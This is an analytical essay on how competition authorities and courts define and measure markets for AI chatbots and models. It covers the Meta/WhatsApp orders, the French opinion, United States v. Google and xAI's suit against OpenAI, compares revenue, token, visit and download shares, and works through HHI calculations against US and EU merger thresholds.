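In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that reach customers through WhatsApp, barring them from offering AI assistants there if the assistant was the main service rather than an incidental one. An airline could presumably still use AI to answer questions about bookings, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT. In November the AGCM (2025) extended its case to this ban. It described chatbots as a different market from messaging, at an early stage of development, and named Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and a smaller newcomer, Luzia, as services already on WhatsApp.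 The only market size it gave was an estimate of $7.3 billion for all generative AI in the EU in 2025, which covers much more than chatbots.

Meta's contract defined general-purpose assistants more precisely than the AGCM did, and the case largely follows that definition. A firm's view of its rivals is useful evidence about a market, but it doesn't establish where users would go if an assistant got worse.

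In December the AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Its announcement, *A576* (2025), refers to "the AI Chatbot services market" without qualification, although the authority had left the market definition open five months earlier. The order is provisional, and the AGCM has until December 31, 2026 to finish the investigation.

The European Commission acted against the same ban at European level, ordering Meta on June 9 to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). By then Meta had replaced the ban with a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice. The Commission found that Meta had "at first sight" been dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. The harm it identified was in a "growing market for general-purpose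 AI assistants". The term "general-purpose" suggests that specialized assistants, such as those for lawyers, fall outside this market, but the announcement does not define the market's boundaries or give market shares.

European law allows the dominant position, the abuse and its effects to be in different markets, as the AGCM explained when it opened its case. An authority therefore needs to establish a high share only in messaging. For AI assistants, it needs to show that the conduct could harm competition, which it can do even if Meta's share of their use is tiny. Neither authority has found Meta, or anyone else, dominant in AI.

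### A sector described without a market

France's Autorité de la concurrence studied AI assistants on its own initiative rather than because of a merger or a complaint. Its opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), examines how competition works in the sector. The opinion expressly doesn't judge any company's conduct on a market, so the authority could describe the industry without deciding which products compete with each other.

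It covers "AI agents", a term it uses both for chatbots that only converse and for systems that carry out tasks for users. The category includes ChatGPT, Claude Code and assistants inside office software, so it combines the consumer and business chatbots that the CMA separated.

The French authority distinguished agents from the models they run on, as the CMA had. It had covered model development in a 2024 opinion, and it found that the agent business is easier to enter. A newcomer can build an agent on another company's model, through an API or by running an open-weight model. The main drawback is dependence on the supplier, which is strongest with an API.

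The opinion also contains some evidence for narrower markets. Access to up-to-date information is an especially high barrier for agents that answer general questions or report the news. For professional uses, a customer's own documents might replace that information. A company could then be a serious competitor in software for law firms without being able to challenge ChatGPT. A single market share for all agents would not show this.

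The authority nevertheless gave one such share, stating that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world's AI agents sector in May 2026. The figure comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and the authority took it from an article on the French news site 01net. The authority didn't specify whether the 84% was a share of users, visits or revenue. The official English summary, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), changes "sector" to "global market", so its readers could easily take the 84% for a share of a market that the authority had defined.

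The Autorité de la concurrence's press release *AI agents* calls the sector "highly concentrated" around the three companies. Without a unit or a market boundary, the 84% figure shows little more than that these companies are large. The authority also excluded the relationship between agents and search engines from its study, even though it found that people increasingly use agents to access the internet.

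### Search engines and chatbots in American courts

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He defined the market as general search engines, excluding social networks and specialized sites such as Amazon and Expedia. Google handled about 89% of queries in that market in 2020.

Mehta found that generative AI might one day transform search but could not yet replace crawling, indexing and ranking web pages, and chatbots did not change how he defined the market. Because search is free to users, he assessed Google's power using evidence about quality, including a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. No authority has cited comparable evidence about a chatbot in the cases described here.

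The evidence had changed by the time Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. Chatbots received little attention as a threat to Google in the 2023 trial, but they were central to the remedies hearings. Mehta kept the market he had drawn but extended the remedies beyond it. He barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app as well as its search engine, so that it could not repeat in AI what it had done in search. He also treated the AI companies' money and technical strength as a reason for caution about harsher measures. Within two years, a market boundary that was reasonable on the 2023 evidence no longer described Google's competition well. Google has appealed.

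In the other American case, Elon Musk's companies xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They alleged a conspiracy to monopolize two markets, smartphones and generative AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

That November, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that he gave no explanation in his written order. According to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*, he cautioned that the ruling was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider disputed facts later. American judges generally assume at this stage that the facts alleged are true, so the order is not a finding that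 a market for generative AI chatbots exists.

The chatbot claim has continued after the smartphone claim ended. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies asked the court to drop their claims against Apple and kept those against OpenAI. The court later refused to let OpenAI see the settlement with Apple because it considered the settlement irrelevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

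The remaining claim is that OpenAI is monopolizing chatbots, so xAI can't rely on power in an older market the way the European authorities do with WhatsApp. It has to establish that chatbots are a market and that OpenAI has power in it. OpenAI would benefit from a wider market definition that includes search engines with AI answers. Suppose people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, 60 million of them with ChatGPT. OpenAI's share is then 60%. If the market also includes 200 million daily searches that Google answers with an AI summary, the share falls to 20%, which would be very hard to present as a monopoly.

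### Whether leaving the market open is justified

| Case | AI products considered | Where the authority or court found power | Status of the AI market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Inflection (UK, 2024) | Consumer chatbots; foundation models | No finding needed | Left open |
| Meta (Italy, 2025) | AI chatbot services | Messaging, provisionally | Left open |
| Meta (EU, 2026) | General-purpose AI assistants | Messaging, provisionally | Named, with no published boundary |
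| French opinion (2026) | AI agents, including chatbots | Not assessed | Not defined |
| *United States v. Google* (2024–25) | Generative AI | General search | Outside the search market; not defined itself |
| xAI v. OpenAI (US, pending) | Generative AI chatbots | Alleged in chatbots, not yet decided | Alleged, not yet tested |

Authorities and courts have found market power only in messaging and search, where one company has led each market for years and even crude figures show it. AI appears in these cases as an area into which that power might spread, or as a possible source of competition to it. This is a sensible way to bring a case, but the decisions therefore contain very little measurement of AI markets.

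An authority can reasonably leave a market's definition open if no plausible boundary would change its decision. Microsoft/Inflection, for example, would have been cleared whichever boundary was used. In a market for all consumer chatbots, Inflection's Pi was too small to matter, and including search engines or office software would have made its share even smaller. In a narrow market for companion chatbots, Pi would have been more important, but Microsoft would have had little presence because it offered Copilot mainly as a way to find and use information from the web.

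The orders against Meta are less secure because the outcome could depend on where the market boundary is drawn. If people regard a search engine with AI answers as a good substitute for an assistant, Google will restrain Meta AI whatever happens on WhatsApp, and excluding Luzia does less harm to competition. But interim measures exist for cases in which waiting for full evidence may do too much harm. Meta will have carried its rivals' assistants without payment during the investigation if the Commission turns out to be wrong, but some of those rivals might have disappeared if the Commission was right and had waited. This justifies leaving the market definition open in a temporary order, though not in a final decision that Meta broke the law.

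The Commission can also regulate virtual assistants without defining an antitrust market. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes obligations on large providers of ten listed kinds of service, including virtual assistants. Constantin notes that the Commission has never designated a virtual assistant under the Act, although its April 2026 review found the Act well suited to AI.

Even when each decision to leave a market's definition open is defensible, it gives authorities little reason to collect the evidence that a definition would require. The CMA used a list of chatbots that Microsoft had chosen, the AGCM used an American survey, and the French authority used a figure from a news article. None of them based its account of the market on the kind of customer survey that Thomas recommends. The next authority therefore has almost no evidence to build on, and numbers like the 84% are used instead.

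Authorities seem to have avoided the question of search more than any other market boundary. The CMA's data covered Perplexity but not Google's search engine, the AGCM didn't discuss search as an alternative to Meta AI, and the French authority ruled the subject out in advance. Yet this boundary is the most likely to change market shares, because so many people search the web every day. If xAI's claims against OpenAI reach trial, the court will probably have to decide whether a Google search with an AI answer belongs in the same market as a question to ChatGPT.

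## Choosing what to count: revenue, tokens, visits or downloads

A market share is a fraction of a total, so whoever calculates it must choose what to count. The French authority's 84% figure for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came without a unit, and headlines often omit the unit too. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. Losing half of its users would mean something different for OpenAI than losing half of its visits or half of its revenue.

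The choice of unit matters more for AI models than for a product like cement, where one ton costs about as much as another and a firm's share of the tons sold is close to its share of revenue. Tokens vary enormously in price, many people use chatbots for free, and some widely used models earn their developers nothing. Thomas examines turnover (the European term for revenue), token volume, web traffic and downloads as possible units. Models reach users in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to find. The OECD also describes market-share data as hard to obtain.

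### Two answers from one gateway

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway and publishes monthly figures on its traffic. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July 2026, when Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens and 65.1% of the spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had about a quarter of the tokens, OpenAI had 12.8% and Google 10.7%. DeepSeek's share of spending was very small. Its cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens at a sixteenth of the average price, which comes to about 1% of spending.

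Price connects the two shares:

share of spending = share of tokens × (developer's average price ÷ average price on the gateway).

Anthropic's average price per token was 65.1/29.8, or about 2.2, times the gateway's average. The average for all other developers combined was 34.9/70.2, or about 0.5, times the gateway's average. Customers therefore paid about 4.4 times as much per token, on average, for Anthropic's models as for other developers' models.

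A company's share of tokens and its share of spending can move in opposite directions. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that between May and June OpenAI's share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 10.3%, while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. In July its token share recovered to 12.8%, but 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, a very cheap model, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Those figures imply that OpenAI's share of spending fell back to about 13% even as its share of tokens rose.

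Spending is a better guide to market power than token counts. Changing models on this gateway takes one line of code, so customers who pay 4.4 times the price presumably don't regard the cheap models as equivalent. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide what quality a task needs and then look for a low price at that level. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. A high share of spending still doesn't establish market power, because a better model may also cost more to run.

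Tokens are a better but imperfect measure of how much work each developer's models do. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for long tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. A developer gains token share without gaining customers if its models write long responses or reread a long document at every step.

### How far the gateway's figures reach

Vercel's data cover only customers who chose to use a gateway. A company that buys everything from one developer under a long contract has little need for one, so the data probably overrepresent customers who like to switch. They also exclude conversations in ChatGPT's own app. Each developer's share also depends on what customers use the models for. In June, Google's models processed 57% of the tokens for personal assistants and less than 2% of those for coding agents, according to Vercel. Coding is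 the largest use on the gateway, so Google's share would be larger on a gateway with fewer programmers.

The spending figures are estimates too. Some customers connect their own accounts with developers, so Vercel values every request at the developer's published list price. Suppose Anthropic gave its customers an average discount of 20% and nobody else gave any. Its 65.1% share at list prices would then be a 60% share of actual spending (52.1 out of 87). Databricks, a data-software company that publishes similar shares for its own gateway, also uses list prices and warns that the resulting figures are not what it bills.

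Other observers report different leaders:

- Open-weight models had 29% of tokens on Vercel in June, compared with the 69% that Tunguz found on OpenRouter in mid-2026.
- a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an investment firm's earlier survey of technology chiefs at large companies, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending.
- In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests studied for Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), a report by a company that sells monitoring software.

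Definitions explain part of the gap between the two gateways. Vercel's open-weight share counts only four developers that serve their own models, so it excludes open-weight models run by independent hosts. The customers also differ, since OpenRouter attracts startups and Vercel attracts companies with finished applications. None of these sources covers the whole market, but writers sometimes treat one as if it did. The News International based the headline *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google’s Gemini in global usage* (2026) on OpenRouter's data, which exclude ChatGPT use in OpenAI's own app.

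The figures also go out of date quickly. Google had nearly 40% of Vercel's tokens in April and DeepSeek had less than 1%; by July DeepSeek had more than twice as many as Google. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 36% in July to 56% in August, while accounting for 14% of estimated spending. In October heise online (2026) put their token share above 70%. Vercel sometimes revises its method, so changes in counting may explain some of this rise. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most traffic on Vercel's gateway now runs on models less than two months old. A competition investigation can take years, so a single model's share can be too old to use long before the decision.

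Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that shares are less reliable in digital markets because zero prices, easy switching and the use of several services at once allow them to change abruptly. DeepSeek is one of Hovenkamp's examples. The token figures support this argument more than the spending figures do. Anthropic had more than 60% of spending in every month Vercel measured up to July, while the ranking by tokens below it changed completely.

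### Revenue and the models that earn none

Revenue is the usual unit in competition cases because it gives more weight to what customers value more. An authority can order developers to hand over their revenue data, but outsiders have to wait for a stock-market filing or find a substitute. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments by 174 million consumers. They found that about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Revenue shares for consumer chatbots therefore describe the choices of a small minority, who are younger and richer than average.

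Measuring by revenue makes developers look large if they have expensive models and paying business customers, and small if they give their models away, earn their money from advertising or haven't started charging. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, notes that Meta now has a closed model at the frontier and an open-weight one, and makes no money directly from either. In the Inflection case, Microsoft told the CMA that it could not provide a revenue share for Inflection because it believed Inflection had not yet begun to earn money from its products.

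A model with no revenue can still affect other developers' prices. If a bank persuades its supplier to cut the price by threatening to move to a free model, all the revenue still goes to the supplier, and revenue figures don't show the free model's effect. Patience likewise argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

Differences in accounting rules can distort revenue shares. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $16, one developer may record $100 of revenue and another $84. The choice of which firms to include matters more. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers only startups, so its total excludes Google and Microsoft. Customers can also buy from those two companies, so the 89% is not a share of the whole market.

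### Web visits and Microsoft's objections

Website visits are the easiest data to obtain on free chatbots. Analytics companies estimate and sell these figures, and Similarweb is the best-known source. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes Similarweb's latest report, which showed a market that was growing and becoming more fragmented, after ChatGPT had held almost all of it a year earlier.

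In the Inflection case, the CMA used Similarweb data supplied by Microsoft, which argued that the data could not produce a meaningful share. The data did not cover chatbots' mobile apps or assistants built into other software, such as Copilot in Microsoft's office programs. They would also miss the use of other companies' services built on an existing assistant, and a chatbot available at several web addresses would be hard to count correctly. Microsoft added that one can learn little about a young industry from a share at one moment.

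These criticisms are sound, and some imply that the data understated Microsoft's share. That share would probably have been higher if the CMA had been able to include the use of Copilot inside office programs. Counting visits favors chatbots that people open in a browser over those built into a phone or word processor. It also gives a ten-second question the same weight as an afternoon of work.

Visits were nevertheless good enough for the 25% test that let the CMA review the deal. ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi had a combined share of 60–70% in the data. If that share was 65%, the true share could be below 25% only if there were at least 1.6 times as many missing visits as counted ones, even if none of them were to these three chatbots. The CMA looked into the chatbots missing from the list and thought that unlikely.

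Assessing competition requires more precision, and the CMA accepted that shares had "material limitations" for that purpose. It tried to get figures for monthly active users, a better unit, from Microsoft, Inflection and other companies, but the replies did not cover some important competitors, so it could not calculate shares on that basis. Only the cruder unit covered most of the market, and shares measured that way were unstable. ChatGPT's share fell from the 60–70% band in February 2024 to the 50–60% band in March.

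### What a download shows

Downloads are the main public evidence on open-weight models because companies can run these models on their own machines, where no one else sees the traffic. Most developers publish them on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to more precise data than the public can see.

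The study counts at most one download per user per day and drops models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Even so, many downloads came from software that fetches an old model automatically. For example, one widely used program for running models downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its developers test new code. To remove such traffic, the study counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it also excludes downloads of older models that people still use.

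Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A cloud company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from that copy counts the same as a hobbyist who downloads it and never opens it. Lambert and Brand (2026) list these problems in *The ATOM Report* and add that some models spread through other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Closed models can't be downloaded, so download shares leave out Claude and most of OpenAI's products.

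Counting downloads favors developers of small models, which run on ordinary computers and are often used by programmers in automated tests. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

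Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are still useful because other data on use show the same trends. Chinese models did overtake American ones in both downloads and OpenRouter tokens during 2025, but the two measures agree less on firms, which a competition authority has to measure. Alibaba's Qwen led downloads by a wide margin, while DeepSeek led on tokens, with 31.1% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2026. The OpenRouter data included only the ten most-used open models each month, which tends to understate the share of a developer like Alibaba with dozens of models. Longpre and colleagues had considered OpenRouter but rejected it because its users and choice of models were too limited.

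### Who gets the credit for an open-weight model

Suppose a gateway processes 100 billion tokens. A closed developer, Birch, accounts for 40 billion. The other 60 billion go to an open-weight model from Cedar, which serves 20 billion itself, while ten independent hosts serve 4 billion each. Crediting the developer makes Cedar the leader:

| Rule | Birch | Cedar | Independent hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
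| Credit the developer | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Credit the host | 40% | 20% | 4% each |
| Leave out the independent hosts' tokens | 67% | 33% | – |
| Keep their tokens in the total, but credit nobody | 40% | 20% | 40% unassigned |

Vercel's published shares count open-weight developers only when those developers serve their own models, which is close to crediting the host. Vercel calls this conservative. When it measures how many companies use open-weight models, it counts all use of those models, regardless of who serves them.

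Neither Cedar nor the hosts have much power over the price of those 40 billion tokens. A host that raised its price would lose customers to the other nine, and Cedar can't raise the price of a model that anyone already has. The hosts also limit what Birch can charge, because its customers could switch to them. The last rule in the table reflects this best. Leaving the tokens out is the worst choice, since it makes Birch look far more powerful than it is. Crediting the tokens to Cedar makes sense for questions other than price, such as who decides what the next version can do or whether it is released.

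Many people download a version of a model that someone other than the original developer has compressed or retrained, so Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit the download to the original developer instead. This choice changes the ranking considerably. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most-downloaded publisher was LM Studio's community, with 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Qwen with 4.6%. LM Studio's community mostly converts other developers' models to run on personal computers, and it would have nothing new to convert if those developers stopped publishing.

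### Use that nobody sells separately

Developers also run models for their own research and programming. No customer pays for this use, and it doesn't appear in gateway data. Alder, the hypothetical developer with 3% of sales, has a much stronger model that it keeps to itself. Suppose all developers' customers together use 1,000 trillion tokens a month, 30 trillion of them from Alder. If Alder uses another 500 trillion internally and its competitors together use 500 trillion internally, Alder's share of all use is 530 trillion out of 2,000 trillion, or 26.5%.

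When authorities measure a market for sales, they generally leave out what a firm makes for itself, because outside customers can't buy it, unless the firm could easily start selling it. If other developers raised their prices, Alder might move some of its computers from research to paying customers, and the 3% would then understate how much it restrains those developers. But it might not do so, because the research could be worth more to Alder than any customer would pay. The larger figure is relevant to a different concern, raised by Korinek and Vipra, about developers using their best models to build the next ones. Only the developers have the records needed to calculate that figure.

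Bundled models reach outside customers but have no price of their own. Suppose the office suite described earlier, which costs $30 a month with AI and $22 without it, has 10 million subscribers, and separate chatbot subscriptions bring in $200 million a month. The suite's market share then depends on how much of its price is counted as AI revenue. Counting the full price adds $300 million and gives it 60%. Counting the $8 difference adds $80 million and gives it 29%, and counting only products with their own price gives it nothing. The price difference is the most defensible choice because it is what subscribers pay to have the AI, but it cannot be calculated once the seller withdraws the cheaper version.

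Counting use instead of revenue helps only partly. Many subscribers may never open the assistant, so an authority would have to count the people who do. In search, a summary can appear above the results whether or not anyone wanted it, so its tokens are weak evidence that the reader chose the model. A survey or an experiment could show how many people would notice if the summaries disappeared, and how many of them would open a chatbot instead.

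### When no unit covers the market

Open-weight models show why Thomas expects three steps to merge into one analysis when the data are incomplete: defining the market, measuring shares and judging power. To decide whether to count a bank's private use of a free model, an authority has to know whether the bank would otherwise pay for a closed one, which is a question about how to define the market. The answer also shows how far the free model restrains the closed model's developer, which the market share was meant to indicate.

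Thomas describes this as a move from a form-based approach, in which a result such as a high share carries legal weight by itself, to one based on the effects on competition. The argument is convincing for a full investigation, where the authority has time to survey customers, but it is harder to apply earlier. A company can estimate its market share before it proposes a merger, but it can't predict the outcome of an open-ended inquiry. Many laws also use shares to decide which cases an authority may examine.

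In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes a dashboard instead of a single measure, with separate indices for market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in firms' positions, switching, and access to important inputs. But the weight of each index varies between technologies and over time, so two authorities could draw different conclusions from the same dashboard.

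An authority can rely on incomplete shares when every plausible unit leads to the same decision, as in the Inflection case, where Pi was small by any measure. When the choice of unit would change the decision, the authority has to choose the one that fits its question. For example, Anthropic's share on Vercel's gateway is 30% by one unit and 65% by another, and these figures would lead to very different conclusions about its power.

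| Unit | Question it fits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Which firms do customers pay, and how much? | Treating free models as if they had no effect on prices |
| Spending at list prices | Which developers' models do a gateway's customers value most? | Reading the estimate as actual revenue |
| Tokens | How much text do each developer's models process? | Presenting one gateway's traffic as worldwide use |
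| Web visits | Which chatbots do people open in a browser? | Missing apps and assistants built into other products |
| Downloads | Which open-weight models do people obtain and build on? | Treating a download as continuing use |

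## Calculating the index and reading it against legal thresholds

Once an authority has a share for each firm, it usually combines the shares into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It squares each percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If four developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is the sum of their squared shares, 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the developer with 40% adds sixteen times as much to the index as the one with 10%, although its share is only four times as large.

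Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Here it is 3.3. The market has four developers, but their unequal sizes make it about as concentrated as one with three equal firms.

When two firms merge and keep their customers, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If the developers with 20% and 10% merge, their contribution goes from 20² + 10² to 30². The difference is 2 × 20 × 10, or 400, which brings the index to 3,400. An authority can calculate this change from the merging firms' shares alone, which helps in an industry where most other shares are unknown. To calculate the index itself, it also needs the other firms' shares, or at least the large ones.

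### Why economists expected the index to track market power

The link between the index and prices comes from a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, several firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. The price settles at the level at which buyers purchase the total output. A firm that produces one more unit earns the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. That price drop costs a large firm more than a small one because it applies to more units, so the large firm restricts its output more.

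Let firm i produce qᵢ units, each extra unit costing it cᵢ. The price P depends on total output Q, and P′ is the change in price when output rises by one unit, a negative number. The firm's profit is highest where

P + P′qᵢ = cᵢ.

Write sᵢ for the firm's share of output on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε for the price elasticity of demand in the whole market. The condition then becomes

(P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ/ε.

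The left side is the firm's margin. At an elasticity of 1.5, a firm with 40% of the market has a margin of 27% and a firm with 10% has a margin of 7%. To find the average margin on the market's sales, multiply each firm's margin by its share and add up:

average margin = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/ε.

The numerator is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. For the four developers it is 0.30, so the average margin is 0.30/1.5, or 20%.

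Even if the model were exactly right, a higher index could accompany lower prices for customers. For example, two developers might each have costs of $4 per million tokens in a market where the price in dollars is 10 minus the total number of units they sell. Each sells 2 units, the price is $6, and the HHI is 5,000. If one developer then cuts its cost to $1, it expands to 4 units and its rival shrinks to 1. This gain in efficiency lowers the price to $5 but raises the HHI to 6,800.

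Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calculates the HHI for each stage of the AI supply chain, cites a 2019 warning by Berry and colleagues against inferring market power directly from concentration. It also cites Shapiro's argument from the same year that an authority has to find out why concentration rose.

General-purpose models also break most of Cournot's assumptions. He assumed that firms sell a uniform product at one price, but customers of Vercel's gateway paid 4.4 times as much for an average Anthropic token as for other developers' tokens. He also assumed that firms choose how much to produce, but developers usually set a price and serve everyone willing to pay it. If two firms with identical products and costs compete on price, they can undercut each other until neither earns any margin, even though the index is 5,000. Hosts of the same open-weight model come closest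 to this case. Cournot's account fits better when computing power is scarce, because a developer with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals.

The margin in the formula is also hard to interpret for AI. It leaves out training costs, so a developer with a 20% margin may still be losing money. For a free chatbot, calculating it requires dividing by a price of zero. The formula also assumes that firms maximize current profit, but many developers don't. There is no good estimate of the elasticity either. The figure of 1.11 from OpenRouter is for customers who could move to another host of the same model, but the formula needs the elasticity for the whole market. If that were 0.5 instead of 1.5, an index of 3,000 would imply an average margin of 60% instead of 20%.

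*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives some evidence that the index and prices move separately. It estimates that the HHI for the sale of language model access fell by 54% between early 2023 and early 2026. The prices of cheap and mid-priced models halved about every 13 and 19 months, respectively, but the prices of flagship models showed hardly any steady trend. Part of that contrast comes from the paper's definition of a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, which excludes any flagship whose price falls to $5 or less.

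### One month on one gateway

Vercel's figures for July 2026 cover only customers who chose to use its gateway, but they are detailed enough to show how the calculation works. Four developers have a published share of tokens:

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29.8% | 888 |
| DeepSeek | about 25% | 625 |
| OpenAI | 12.8% | 164 |
| Google | 10.7% | 114 |
| Total | 78.3% | 1,791 |

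The other 21.7% belongs to developers without a published share. Vercel ranks Google fourth, with 10.7%, so none of these developers can have more than that. The index is therefore highest, at about 2,020, if two of them have 10.7% each and a third has the remaining 0.3%. Without the ranking, the upper limit would be about 2,260, with one firm holding the full 21.7%.

The lower limit can also be raised. DeepSeek and three other open-weight developers, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, together had 36% of tokens, which leaves about 11% for those three. They add at least 40 to the index, which is what they would add if they were equal in size. The index was therefore between about 1,830 and 2,020, equivalent to between five and five and a half equal firms. Vercel gives DeepSeek's share only as "a quarter", and a difference of one percentage point in that share would move these limits by about 50.

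Anthropic's 65.1% share of spending contributes 4,238 points to the index. The four largest developers had 89% of spending, so the other three shared about 24%. They add at least 190 points, which brings the index to about 4,430 or more, equivalent to little more than two equal firms. Anthropic took over 80% of spending on coding agents, so the index for that segment was above 6,400 whatever the other shares were.

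Squaring also magnifies errors in the largest share. If unrecorded discounts meant that Anthropic's true share was 60%, its contribution to the index would fall from 4,238 to 3,600. This is a drop of about 15%, roughly twice the percentage drop in the share.

The index doesn't measure whether the same firms stay on top, so an industry whose leaders keep changing can have the same score as one whose leaders never change. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 10.7% in July, which cut its contribution to the index from almost 1,600 points to 114. Over the same period, DeepSeek's contribution rose from less than 1 point to 625.

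### Merger thresholds in the United States and Europe

American authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. This rule comes from the December 2023 guidelines; the 2010 version required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines also presume that a merger is illegal if it gives a firm more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100. This second presumption goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court case about two Philadelphia banks. Companies can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would quickly enter the market.

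The 2023 guidelines are still in force in December 2026. The two agencies jointly decided to keep them after the change of administration, according to the Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights*. The guidelines guide the agencies but don't bind the courts. The Supreme Court hasn't decided a merger case on its merits since 1975, and the Congressional Research Service was unsure whether judges would give market structure as much weight as the guidelines do.

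Quillian and Nabili (2025) point out in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* that the lower threshold restored the level used before 2010. It covers many more deals than the 2010 threshold did. According to ION Analytics, Muris, a former FTC chairman, warned that authorities might now challenge mergers that reduce six equal firms to five, which they had rarely done outside the energy sector. Such a merger raises the index from 1,667 to 2,222, which is below the 2010 threshold but well above the present one. Even a merger that reduces seven equal firms to six just exceeds the present threshold, at 1,837. Kades, an official at the Department of Justice, called the change conservative and said that research might support stricter levels.

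European thresholds work the other way round. They identify mergers that probably don't need a closer look, and exceeding them creates no presumption of harm. Under the 2004 guidelines, the European Commission is unlikely to object to a merger between competitors if the resulting index is:

- below 1,000
- between 1,000 and 2,000, with a rise of less than 250
- above 2,000, with a rise of less than 150

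The last two don't apply if one of the merging firms is a recent entrant with a small share, is an important innovator whose share understates its role, or already has half the market. They also don't apply if firms in the market own large stakes in each other. Several of these circumstances are common in AI.

The Commission presented new guidelines on December 7, 2026, after pressure from Germany and France described in Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). They cover mergers notified from January 1, 2027, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026), so the 2004 levels still apply until then.

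The Commission's April draft would allow more mergers. According to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, the draft adds a safe harbor for any merger with a combined market share below 25%, whatever the index. It drops the category for an index above 2,000, but keeps a similar one for small rises in the index if the combined share is below 50%.

Suppose OpenAI and Google merged their model businesses, and an authority treated the gateway's tokens as the market. The merged firm would have a 23.5% share, and the index would rise by 274 to between about 2,100 and 2,300. American authorities would presume the merger illegal, though they would not have under the 2010 guidelines. The merger would exceed the index levels in the EU's 2004 guidelines, although under those guidelines a combined share of 25% or less already counts in a merger's favor. Under the April draft, it would fall within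 the new safe harbor.

If market shares were measured by spending instead, nearly any purchase by Anthropic would be suspect. Anthropic had 65.1% of the market, so buying a firm with just 0.8% would raise the index by more than 100. Buying Moonshot, which had 2.3% of the gateway's spending, would raise it by about 300.

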